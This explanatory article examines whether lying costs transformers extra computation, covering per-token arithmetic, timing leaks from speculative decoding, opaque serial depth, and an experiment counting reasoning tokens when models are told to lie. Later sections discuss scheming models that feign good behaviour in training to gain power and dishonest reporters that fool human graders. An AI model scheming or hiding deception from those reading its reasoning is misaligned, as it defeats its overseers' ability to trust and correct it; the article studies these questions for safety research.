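# The computational cost of deception in fixed-depth transformers

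## Why response time does not reveal effort within a forward pass

The computational cost of deception is the extra work, if any, that a system does to state something false instead of the truth. Psychologists have studied this cost in people for decades, mostly by measuring response times. Response time is a poor measure for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the basic step by which they produce text takes the same amount of calculation whatever the text is about. Finding out whether lying is harder for a model than telling the truth therefore requires first defining "cost" and then finding another way to measure it.

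There is solid evidence that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies in which 3,307 participants gave both truthful and deceptive answers at a computer. The lies took longer by about one standard deviation (d = 1.049 after a correction for publication bias). The usual explanation is that a liar retrieves the truth, holds it back and selects something else to say, while an honest person only retrieves the truth. Detecting the effect requires careful measurement. Two older meta-analyses of interviews, in which researchers often timed the answers with a stopwatch, found almost no difference. Theorists also expect a well-rehearsed lie to come easily and allow that the truth is sometimes harder to say.

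### What happens in a forward pass

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part compares the vector at each position with the vectors at all earlier positions and computes a score for every pair. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to mix in information from the earlier positions. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

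Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. It carries whatever one layer has computed about a token, such as the true answer to a question, to later layers. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to this probability distribution over the next token. The software around the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass.

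In a fixed-depth transformer, every token goes through the same number of layers, whatever its content. A person can pause over a hard question, but a model with 32 layers always produces its next-token distribution after layer 32. It can compute for longer on a question only by generating more tokens, such as the reasoning tokens that many current models write before their final answer.

### The arithmetic of one token

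Nearly all the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters, the numbers that training has set. Each parameter in such a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass needs about two operations per parameter. Attention adds a second term, because the model has to compare the current token with everything before it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate, which with the attention term counted in full comes to

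operations per token ≈ 2 × N + 4 × n × d × L

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of tokens in the context, d the width of the residual stream and L the number of layers.

Kaplan and colleagues had a 2 where this formula has a 4. They counted the multiplication that produces the attention scores but left out the one that applies the resulting weights to the earlier positions, as the side-by-side counts in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) show. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights model for code, includes both. Papers about training often halve the result because the average token in a training text has only half of that text before it. A token generated at the end of a context has the whole context before it, so the factor of 4 applies.

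Every quantity in the formula is either a fixed property of the model or a length, so the meaning of a sentence affects which numbers the model multiplies but not how many multiplications it performs. An attention weight close to zero takes as much computation as a large one, because the model must compute the weight before anything can depend on its size. The number of sequential steps does not depend on meaning either. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts one forward-pass depth for reading the whole prompt and one more for each token generated.

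For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and 8.03 billion parameters, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The parameter term is therefore about 16 billion operations per token, or 15 billion if we exclude the half a billion parameters in the input vector table, which the model looks up without multiplying. The attention term is 4 × 4,096 × 32, or 524,288 operations, for each token in the context.

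| Tokens in context | Parameter term (billions) | Attention term (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.1 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 52.4 | 68.5 |

Adding the instruction "Answer with a lie." lengthens the prompt by about five tokens. These add 2.6 million operations to each token the model generates afterwards, about 0.02% of 16 billion. The model also processes the five tokens once, alongside the rest of the prompt, which takes some 80 billion operations. Neither amount is due to deception, since "Answer with a fact." is just as long and requires just as many operations.

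Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in two prompts with the same number of tokens, and it answers "Canberra" to one and "Sydney" to the other. If each answer is a single token, the model does the same number of operations for both. If "Canberra" were two tokens instead, the true answer would take one more forward pass than the false one.

### What does vary in a served system

Chatbots nonetheless answer at very different speeds, and some of the causes depend on what the conversation is about. A longer context increases the computation needed for each token, as the table shows. The number of tokens in the answer matters more, because generating them one by one takes up most of the response time (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024, *Time Will Tell*). A slow answer is therefore usually a long one. Companies also batch requests, running many users' conversations through the model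 together, so the wait also depends on how busy the server is.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and route each token to only a few of them. *Black-Box Inference* lists one model that uses 8 of its 128 experts, and 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters, for any given token. The content determines which experts the model uses, but it always uses eight, so the number of operations stays the same. The time can still change, because the experts often sit on different chips, and a chip that receives many tokens from a batch finishes after the others.

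In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) starts from the observation that large models often have spare arithmetic capacity while they wait for data from memory. The large model accepts a drafted token if it gives that token at least the probability the small model gave it. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output follows exactly the distribution that the large model would have produced alone.

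With speculative decoding, the number of operations per delivered token depends on content. If the large model accepts a drafted token with probability 0.8 and the small model drafts five at a time, each pass of the large model yields 3.69 tokens on average, and the total arithmetic is 1.63 times that of ordinary generation. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, each pass yields 1.97 tokens on average, and the total is about three times the ordinary arithmetic. Both totals leave out the small amount of computation used for drafting. A pass over a given number of tokens still takes a fixed amount of computation, but the number of passes varies, and so does the share of their computation that the system discards.

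This makes timing informative about something other than effort. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) sorted the common methods of speeding up models by whether they make timing depend on the data. Storing the parameters at lower precision does not, but speculative decoding does, and so does mixture of depths, which lets some tokens skip layers and so gives up the fixed depth. They could identify the topic of a conversation with a precision above 90% using only the timing of encrypted traffic from open-source systems that used such data-dependent methods.

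The timing mainly reflects how predictable the text is. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) split ten benchmarks by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. With Qwen3-8B as the large model, one pass produced 5.4 to 6.4 tokens on the low-entropy half, depending on the type of drafter, and 3.3 to 3.7 on the high-entropy half. Traffic also affects the timing. One drafter's speed-up fell from 2.67 times with a single request to 1.49 times with 64 simultaneous requests. Drafting is now common, and Zhou and colleagues name Qwen3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning among the models that come with support for it.

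The link is much weaker for single tokens. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, collected almost 100,000 drafted tokens from one pair of small, older models and found correlations of only −0.15 to −0.20 between entropy and acceptance. Casual chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate of the four kinds of text he tested. Acceptance depends on whether the two models agree, and Abdellatif thinks both favour the same stock phrases, so the drafter often guesses right even where many continuations are possible.

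Such a system could well take longer to produce a lie. The question about Australia has one true answer and many false ones, so a drafter will more often fail to predict the large model's answer when that answer is false. But a request to name any city in Europe would be slow for the same reason, and answering it involves no deception. A familiar falsehood, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, would probably be produced quickly.

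### Lying, error and indifference to truth

A model that answers "Sydney" may have got there in different ways. It may be lying, meaning that the prompt told it to give a false answer and it can give the true one when asked normally. It may be mistaken, with no true answer to suppress. Or it may answer without regard to truth, which Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, call bullshitting, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The arithmetic of the forward pass is the same in all three cases. But the psychologists' explanation predicts extra work only for the lie, because only a liar needs the truth in order to avoid it. An experiment that groups all false answers together will obscure any such difference.

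Morales and colleagues gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions. When told to play a truth-teller, the models picked the correct option at least 99.9% of the time, so ignorance is very unlikely to explain the false answers they gave when playing a liar.

Indifference to the truth is harder to produce by instruction. With four options per question, a model that chose at random would be right 25% of the time. Told to answer without regard for truth, Google's Gemma was right 11.9% of the time, Qwen 41.2% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 76.1%. Gemma avoided the correct answers, much as a liar would, while GPT-OSS mostly kept giving them. Morales and colleagues note that a model's built-in preferences make random choice unlikely. The condition still differs from lying, but it is a weak approximation of a speaker who answers without considering what is true.

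### Four senses of cost

People who ask whether lying is costly for a model may have any of four things in mind, and the answers can differ.

The simplest sense of effort is the number of operations the model carries out. The architecture guarantees that this number is the same for a truth and a lie within one forward pass, provided the sequences are the same length. The total over a whole response can differ if a model instructed to lie writes more tokens before it answers.

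The computation a task requires is the smallest amount that would be enough to do it. Llama 3.1 8B uses 16 billion operations to predict the word after "the United States of" and the same number to predict the last digit of a long multiplication, although the first task surely requires far less. A lie might require more steps than the truth, one to find the true answer and another to replace it, and so might occupy more of the 32 layers. The model would still use 16 billion operations per token, but fewer of them would be unnecessary.

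Representing both the true answer and the false one may also leave the model less room for other information. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, and they must carry everything that later layers will use from that position. Whether other information loses room depends on how full the vector already was.

A user would notice lost performance as a less convincing lie or more mistakes on a second task given at the same time. It is the most practical of the four but the least useful for identifying causes. Accuracy can drop because the model ran out of layers, because its representations interfered with each other, or because the prompt was confusing.

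The computation a lie requires, the computation the model uses, and the accuracy it loses are not safe proxies for one another. Suppose a lie requires two more layers than the truth and the model has ten to spare. The model then uses the same amount of computation for both and loses no accuracy, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the lie required no extra computation. It is just as easy to overestimate what a lie requires. A model may write three hundred reasoning tokens before a lie it could have produced at once, in which case the length of the trace shows how much computation it used but not how much it needed.

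### What a matched control has to hold equal

All four senses compare a lie with a baseline, and the result depends heavily on which baseline is used. The same problem arises in research on human lie detection. No response is unique to lying, as Suchotzki and colleagues stress, so every test needs a baseline, and researchers still dispute what a proper one is. For a language model, a matched control is a condition without deception that has the same question, prompt length, instruction complexity and number of acceptable answers as the lying condition. If the measure is time or total computation, the answers must also have the same number of tokens.

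The experiment by Morales and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate deception's effect on response length, even with nearly identical prompts. Their truth-teller had one acceptable option out of four while their liar had three, and in some of the reasoning texts the model deliberates over which wrong answer to choose. The liar role also needs more interpretation than the truth-teller role, and some of the texts dwell on what the role demands. The indifference prompt conflicted with another instruction to think carefully. Morales and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems, any of which could lengthen a response independently of deception.

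Some of these differences are easy to remove. Offering two options instead of four leaves a lying model only one wrong answer to choose. A question such as "Which of these cities is not the capital of Australia?" is an even closer comparison, because the model presumably has to identify the true capital, set it aside and name the other city, but still answers honestly. If lying takes more computation than answering this question, the difference may be due to deception. If it takes the same amount, the extra computation comes from working around a known answer, which honest tasks also require.

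Developers train chat models to be honest, so an instruction to lie goes against a habit, and Morales and colleagues list this conflict among the possible reasons for longer reasoning. An experimenter who regards the conflict as a nuisance will want a control that includes a similar one, such as an instruction to be rude. But people are slow to lie largely because they have to hold back a habitual honest response, so a control that cancels this conflict may also cancel the effect under study. Experimenters have to choose the control before the experiment, because the same data can show that lying takes longer reasoning when compared with one control but not with the other.

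## What theory predicts about the computation a lie needs

The usual explanation of why lying takes longer than telling the truth assumes that a liar has to retrieve the truth before rejecting it. If so, some steps of a lie must happen in order. The theoretical question is how many dependent steps a lie requires, and whether they fit into one forward pass.

Some lies probably need more sequential steps than a transformer can perform in one forward pass. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems can be solved in a reasonable time but require many sequential steps, however many processors work in parallel. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning when each action changes, partly by chance, what happens next. A liar who has to anticipate an interrogator's questions, and how each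 answer will affect the next question, faces a similar problem. Most lies are much simpler, so we need to measure how many steps a lie takes and how many a model has available.

### Circuit depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the length of a computation by its circuit depth. A circuit breaks a computation into small operations called gates. In their version, a gate either applies a reasonably smooth function to one number or combines two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that do not depend on one another can run at the same time, so placing more of them side by side adds no depth.

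Many circuits can compute the same function. The depth of a neural network f is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (maximum over paths P in C of the length of P)

The minimum includes only circuits of size at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this limit, a lookup table with the correct output for every possible input would qualify, even though it would be too large to build.

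A small network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units each has a circuit depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights at once (depth 1) and replaces any negative results with zero (depth 1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies those four results by its own weights (depth 1), adds the products in two pairs at once and then adds the two totals (depth 2), and replaces a negative result with zero (depth 1), for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies (depth 1) and adds (depth 2) in the same way, for a depth of 3.

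### Opaque serial depth

Reasoning tokens divide a long computation into stages that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable stage and the next. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in the computation as interpretable, find the depth of the function that produces each one from the others, and take the largest depth. In an ordinary transformer every token is interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at the end of the longest context.

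Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers. In 52 of them, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and each adds 185 gates to the longest path. The other ten cover the whole context of T tokens, and each adds 165 + 2 log₂ T. Reading in a token and producing the output takes another 52 gates, so

opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

which comes to 11,662 at the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, with the logarithm rounded up to 17.

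The figure of 11,662 is an upper bound, and the model may take fewer steps to answer a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the gates in a circuit they could write down, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, and a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 14,856 for the same model. Of the 185 gates in a typical layer, 140 only add up long lists of numbers, so the bound is not a count of reasoning steps. A model may also leave much of its depth unused. If Gemma had computed the answer "Canberra" by layer 30 and the remaining layers changed nothing, the gates in those layers would still count towards the bound.

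*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version of opaque serial depth that developers can calculate before they train a model. Its gates can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. One gate can therefore replace several of the earlier kind, so the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954.

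For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up, where L is again the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and n the number of tokens in the context. Llama 3.1 8B has a depth of about 2,400 at 1,000 tokens and 2,624 at 100,000. Depth rises by only 9% over a range in which the arithmetic per token roughly quadruples.

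Their other change is to the definition of a readable token. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, later training has not added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. Reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. A low bound therefore means that a long calculation has to pass through tokens, but a reader may be unable to find the lie in them.

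The definition can also overstate how much depth is useful for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two normalisation routines in each of 61 layers account for 12,200 gates on the longest path. Each routine takes only 16 numbers as input and has no learned parameters, so a model could hardly use it to construct a lie. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### Designs that compute for longer without writing

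Other designs can change the bound by much more than a longer context does.

| Design | Longest chain without a readable token |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers | One loop × the number of loops |
| Simple recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | Grows in proportion to the number of tokens |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds vectors back in place of tokens | One forward pass × the number of reasoning steps |
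| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No fixed limit |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole block of text repeatedly | One revision if the intermediate states are readable, all of them if not |

A latent-reasoning model that takes 1,000 steps before it answers has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, and it could construct an elaborate lie without writing any text. Recurrence adds less depth in Mamba, which has a mathematically equivalent form that processes tokens in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues assign it only a moderately higher depth than a transformer.

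For diffusion models, opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model that revises its text up to 48 times and passes vectors as well as tokens from one revision to the next. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the vectors are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The researchers found that they could reduce each vector to its eight most probable tokens without harming performance on their benchmarks, and they favour the lower figure. Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as deep, because it did not learn the vectors by imitating human text.

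By their count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### The steps of a one-word lie

Suppose a prompt instructs a standard transformer to lie about the capital of Australia. The lie has the following parts.

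| Step | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|
| Retrieve the true answer, Canberra | Only the question |
| Register the intent to lie | Only the instruction |
| Find other plausible answers | Only the question |
| Exclude Canberra | The true answer and the intent |
| Choose Sydney | The exclusion and the other answers |

The first three steps can run in parallel, so the longest chain is retrieval, exclusion and choice. An honest answer also needs retrieval and a final choice, which leaves exclusion as the only extra link. Even that can be very short. A network could score each city by

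score = p + i × t

where p is how plausible the city sounds as an answer, t is 5 for the true capital and 0 for every other city, and i is +1 under an instruction to be honest and −1 under an instruction to lie. Let p be 3 for Sydney and 2 for Canberra. The honest scores are 7 for Canberra and 3 for Sydney. Under the instruction to lie, Canberra falls to −3 and Sydney wins with 3. The network does one multiplication and one addition in both cases, so the lie takes no more depth than the truth. Only a network that never lied could leave out the multiplication, and it would save a single gate.

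For yes/no questions on any subject, adding a gate that reverses the answer turns a circuit that always tells the truth into one that always lies, and vice versa. The shallowest circuits for the two tasks therefore differ in depth by at most one gate. To lie reliably about hard yes/no questions, a model must do nearly all the computation needed to answer them correctly, but almost no more. Experiments are needed to show whether real models have learned to lie this efficiently.

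### A lie that has to fit ten earlier statements

A suspect who has already made ten false statements about an evening will find the next lie harder, because it must also agree with the earlier ones. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, observes that honest people don't have to work to keep their statements consistent. They recall what happened, and true statements cannot contradict one another.

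The extra depth depends on how the statements are related. If each statement can rule out a candidate answer independently, a network can compare a candidate with all ten at once and combine the results in four levels, since four rounds of pairing are enough for ten items. Testing fifty candidates at the same time takes more gates but no more depth. But suppose the time the suspect claims she left work determines which train she caught, the train determines whom she met, and so on through all ten statements. The network then has to work out each conclusion before the next, unless it has learned a shortcut. If every link took four layers, the chain would take 40, which is more than Llama 3.1 8B has but fewer than the 62 in Gemma 3 27B.

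Keeping a lie consistent takes the same work as keeping a novel's plot consistent, but the novelist deceives no one. In a matched control for a lie that must satisfy ten constraints, the model would therefore continue an invented story under the same constraints.

### When a lie requires extra tokens

Let s be the number of layers that the lie takes in sequence, by the shortest method the model has learned, and let D be the number of layers in one forward pass. In a standard transformer, attention passes information from earlier layers to later ones. The result of a late layer can return to the first layer only as a token that the model has written. A sequence of k passes therefore supplies a chain of at most k × D layers. If the lie itself is one token long, the last pass produces it, so

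intermediate tokens required ≥ s / D − 1

with s / D rounded up to a whole number. In a model with 62 layers, a lie that takes 50 layers requires no intermediate tokens, and one that takes 150 requires at least two. Two tokens from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 can convey only 36 bits of information, so the model would probably need more than the minimum.

A lie requires visible tokens only if it takes more serial steps than the model's layers can perform in one forward pass. A one-word lie about a capital city should need none, while a lie that depends on a long chain of earlier statements might need some. Even then, the extra tokens can be attributed to lying only if the true answer requires fewer.

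The inequality gives only a minimum, so the longer reasoning that Morales and colleagues observed is not evidence that the lies needed it. Filler tokens can also help a model, but they add positions for parallel work and do not lengthen the chain of sequential steps.

### Arguments that honesty is faster

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that developers could favour honest models by penalising slow computation during training. This could work if deceiving people takes more computation than being honest with them.

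*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening. An honest reporter translates what the predictor has inferred. A bad reporter predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both do equally well in training as long as the people grading them can tell what happened.

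The honest reporter may not be faster than the bad one, even though the bad reporter has to simulate a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, while the honest reporter only looks up the answer. The predictor's model of the world might be far larger than a person's, and if it had 10¹³ variables, finding the diamond in it could take more work than simulating the person. The honest reporter might save time by reusing inferences that the predictor has already made. This would help only if the training questions required difficult inferences, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not show that they would. They considered the approach more promising than their earlier proposals but left open whether it would work.

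They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor usually works out that a robber has taken the diamond before it works out whether the video will show the theft, so an honest reporter could answer sooner. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with it, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe but not yet certain whether he will take it, so the misleading answer is available before the true one.

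Christiano, Cotra and Xu also proposed penalising inconsistency across many situations, which might force a bad reporter to consider an exponentially large number of cases. They then objected that a reporter could learn to look consistent. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, describes another fast but dishonest method, in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that match the video. This method is much simpler and faster than honest translation whenever simulating a person is.

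These counterexamples refute the claim that a dishonest answer always takes longer, but they do not show that lying takes little computation. The bad reporter can be fast because it never works out what is true, which makes it more like a speaker who is indifferent to truth than a liar. Many of its answers are correct, because people are often right about what they see. A reporter that had to give a false answer every time would need to work out what was true.

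Carlsmith applied the speed argument to scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goals and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith estimated only the computation needed to work out that good performance serves its goals, imagining a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps. This reasoning would take at least ten steps, or about 0.1% of the computation the model could otherwise devote to its task.

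The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a step. Ten gates are 0.09% of Gemma 3 27B's 11,662, but ten layers are 16% of its 62. Because the length of a pass is fixed, scheming would hurt performance on the task only if the model needed those steps for the task and could not do both kinds of reasoning in parallel. Carlsmith acknowledges that parallel processing or memory could reduce the disadvantage of the extra reasoning, and that differences this small may not matter unless training optimises the model very hard. His best guess is still that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers gain from having simpler goals.

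A later essay, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, doubts that speed matters for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which reason at length in writing before answering. It predicts with 75% probability that a comparable amount of training would fail to remove scheming from a model that started with it, even with a mild penalty on length. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. The essay also argues that powerful scheming probably takes more serial steps than one forward pass contains. If so, a standard transformer would have to do some of it in its written reasoning.

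### Lies stored in the weights

The step analysis assumes that a model constructs its lie when asked the question, but training can do that work in advance. In the circuits of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, selecting any entry from Gemma's table of 262,144 tokens takes 18 gates. Recalling a fact takes more than one such lookup, but the depth of the recall does not depend on whether the fact is true. If training has linked the question about Australia, together with an instruction to lie, to "Sydney", the model can retrieve "Sydney" with as little computation as "Canberra", without retrieving the truth first or excluding it. The answer is still a lie in the sense used here, provided the model says "Canberra" when asked normally.

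Developers can also train a model to do several steps of reasoning within one pass instead of writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the depth of the pass. Training may teach a model to compute a lie in the available layers, but only if the shortest possible chain of steps for that lie fits within them.

A stored lie takes up parameters instead of computation steps. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a schemer that stores its decision to perform well, which saves it from repeating the reasoning but takes up space in the network. The space needed grows quickly when the right lie depends on what the model has said before. Ten earlier statements with two possible versions each produce 1,024 combinations, and a pure lookup would need an entry for each. With thirty statements, a single question would need over a billion entries. Storage works well for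 a lie the model has often seen in training, but a lie that has to fit a new conversation still requires computation when the model answers.

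## Reasoning tokens when models are told to lie

A model that reasons in writing can use more forward passes on one question than on another, and researchers can count these passes by counting tokens. Morales and colleagues treated the token count as the counterpart of human response time. All three models they tested wrote more reasoning tokens when playing a liar than when playing a truth-teller, with about a tenth more in one model and three times as many in another. The cause is harder to establish because the liar's task differed from the truth-teller's in several ways besides the lie.

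### The experiment

The models were Google's Gemma-4-e4b, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each of the 210 questions had one correct option and three incorrect ones. Analytic questions gave the model a rule and a case to apply it to, such as whether a student who falsely claims to have handed in an assignment has broken a rule against misleading people. Descriptive questions asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud. Normative questions asked what someone should do.

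Morales and colleagues used a system prompt to tell each model to role play as a truth-teller, a liar or someone who speaks without regard for truth. In the user message, they asked it to think step by step and reply with a single letter. The visible answers were therefore all about the same length, and nearly all the variation in response length came from the reasoning. Every question started a new conversation. After setting some runs aside as a reserve, the researchers had 20 passes through all the questions and roles for Gemma, 19 for GPT-OSS and 11 for Qwen, or 31,500 responses in total.

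A few very long reasoning texts would dominate an ordinary average, so the researchers took the natural logarithm of each token count before comparing the roles. For each model they fitted a regression of the form

ln(tokens) = a + b + u + v + error

where a is the average for the truth-teller, b is the average change when the model plays another role, u is how far the question's usual reasoning length departs from the average, and v is how far the effect of the role on that question departs from b. The terms u and v keep a handful of unusual questions from passing as a general effect.

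Because b is a difference between two logarithms, e^b is how many times as long the reasoning is in the other role. Qwen used 68.0% fewer tokens when telling the truth than when lying, or 0.32 times as many. It therefore used 1 / 0.32, or about 3.1, times as many when lying, which corresponds to a b of 1.14. These are ratios of geometric means, which give less weight to very long texts than ordinary averages do.

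| Model | Reduction from lying to truth-telling | Liar ÷ truth-teller | Indifferent ÷ truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen | 68.0% | 3.1 | 4.0 |

All the differences from truth-telling are statistically significant. They are also differences in computation, since each token takes roughly the same number of operations at these lengths.

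In Gemma, the effect varied with the type of question. Lying took 22.7% more tokens than truth-telling on analytic questions and 11.3% more on normative ones, but the 1.6% difference on descriptive questions was not significant. Morales and colleagues suggest that descriptive questions involve too few steps for a difference to appear. That explanation fits somewhat poorly with the idea that a liar adds one fixed step of rejecting the truth, because a fixed step should make the largest percentage difference where the rest of the reasoning is shortest. In GPT-OSS, lying roughly doubled the reasoning for all three types. The ratio was slightly higher for questions with no moral content (2.3) than for questions about honesty and deception (2.0), so morally sensitive subjects do not seem to explain the increase.

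Even though the researchers had turned reasoning on, Gemma skipped it in 28.4% of truth-teller trials, 8.2% of indifferent trials and 5.8% of liar trials. The ratio of 1.1 covers only responses with reasoning. Counting the others as zero tokens raises the liar's average to roughly 1.5 times the truth-teller's. The liar role also made Gemma more likely to reason on descriptive questions, so the null result for those questions applies only to the length of the reasoning when there was any.

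The main analysis left out answers that contradicted the role. Almost all of these were true answers from the liar, which made up 3.7% of Gemma's liar responses, 2.7% of GPT-OSS's and 2.5% of Qwen's. Leaving them out cannot explain a twofold or threefold difference, but it could matter a little for Gemma. If the excluded responses were half as long as the others, including them would reduce the liar's excess from about 11% to 9%. The researchers also replaced unusable responses, which made up 4.5% of Qwen's data and 0.2% of GPT-OSS's, with answers to the same question in the same role from the reserve runs.

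### Why the indifferent role matters

Morales and colleagues included the indifferent role to separate lying from simply saying something untrue. They predicted that it would take the fewest tokens of the three roles because it gives the model no truth to suppress. Instead, Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many tokens in this role as when lying, and Qwen used 29.4% more.

Suppressing the truth is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the longer reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-OSS, which used about twice as many tokens in the indifferent role as in truth-telling, even though most of its final answers in that role were correct. If an unusual role can double the length of the reasoning without a lie, the unusualness of the liar role may also have lengthened the reasoning.

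Suppression could still be part of the explanation. Gemma mostly avoided the correct option in the indifferent role, so it may have identified and rejected the truth there too. Some of GPT-OSS's reasoning in that role is instead about the conflict with the instruction to think carefully, so two roles can use the same number of reasoning tokens for different reasons.

The researchers have published their data, so someone could test this without running the models again. For each question, they could compare the indifferent responses that ended in a true answer with those that ended in a false one. The role and the prompt are the same for both, and if rejecting the truth takes extra tokens, the false answers should have longer reasoning.

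### Other explanations for the longer reasoning

Some of the passages that Morales and colleagues quote fit the theory of suppression. In one, GPT-OSS identifies D as correct, rules D out because the model is playing a liar, notes that A, B and C are all false, and picks A. Other passages fit other explanations. The researchers did not count how often each kind occurs, so the examples don't show what most of the extra tokens contain.

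A model told to lie may spend some of its reasoning tokens working out what the role requires. One of the texts Qwen generated in the liar role includes the question of whether the role applies to the choice of letter at all. Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* that roles involving no lying can also lengthen reasoning severalfold, although they designed their roles to be inefficient.

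One control would be to ask many questions in the same conversation. In the experiment, every question started a new conversation, so the model had to interpret the role each time. Over fifty questions in a row, the model should need less effort to interpret the role, but it would still have to find and reject each true answer. Another control would be an honest role that leads to the same choice, such as an examiner who always points out a false option.

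The experiment also needs more than one wording for each role. The regression accounts for differences between questions, which gives some reason to expect the result to hold for similar questions. It cannot account for differences between prompts because there was only one liar prompt, so any effect could come from that prompt's wording rather than from lying.

Only a model told to lie had several acceptable answers, since it could give any of the three false options. In some of its reasoning texts, Gemma compares these options before settling on one. In one of Qwen's, the model favours the most plausible falsehood because it would make the lie convincing.

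The number of options also affects how long people take to lie. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) asked participants to name the colour of a square or lie about it. Lying caused a longer delay when participants could choose from two or three false colours than when only one was available.

An experiment could separate the effect of lying from the effect of having more answers to choose from. Half the questions would have one true option and three false ones, and the other half would have three true options and one false one. If the number of choices explains the longer reasoning, the truth-teller should reason longer than the liar on the second half. If lying explains it, the liar should reason longer on both halves. Searching for the most convincing falsehood takes additional work, but a quiz writer looking for a tempting wrong answer also does that work, and would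 be a suitable control for it.

One possible explanation is that the instruction to lie conflicts with the model's honesty training. In some of its texts, Qwen writes that the instruction may be a test of whether it will break its guidelines. Morales and colleagues also cite *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which found that reasoning makes models more honest.

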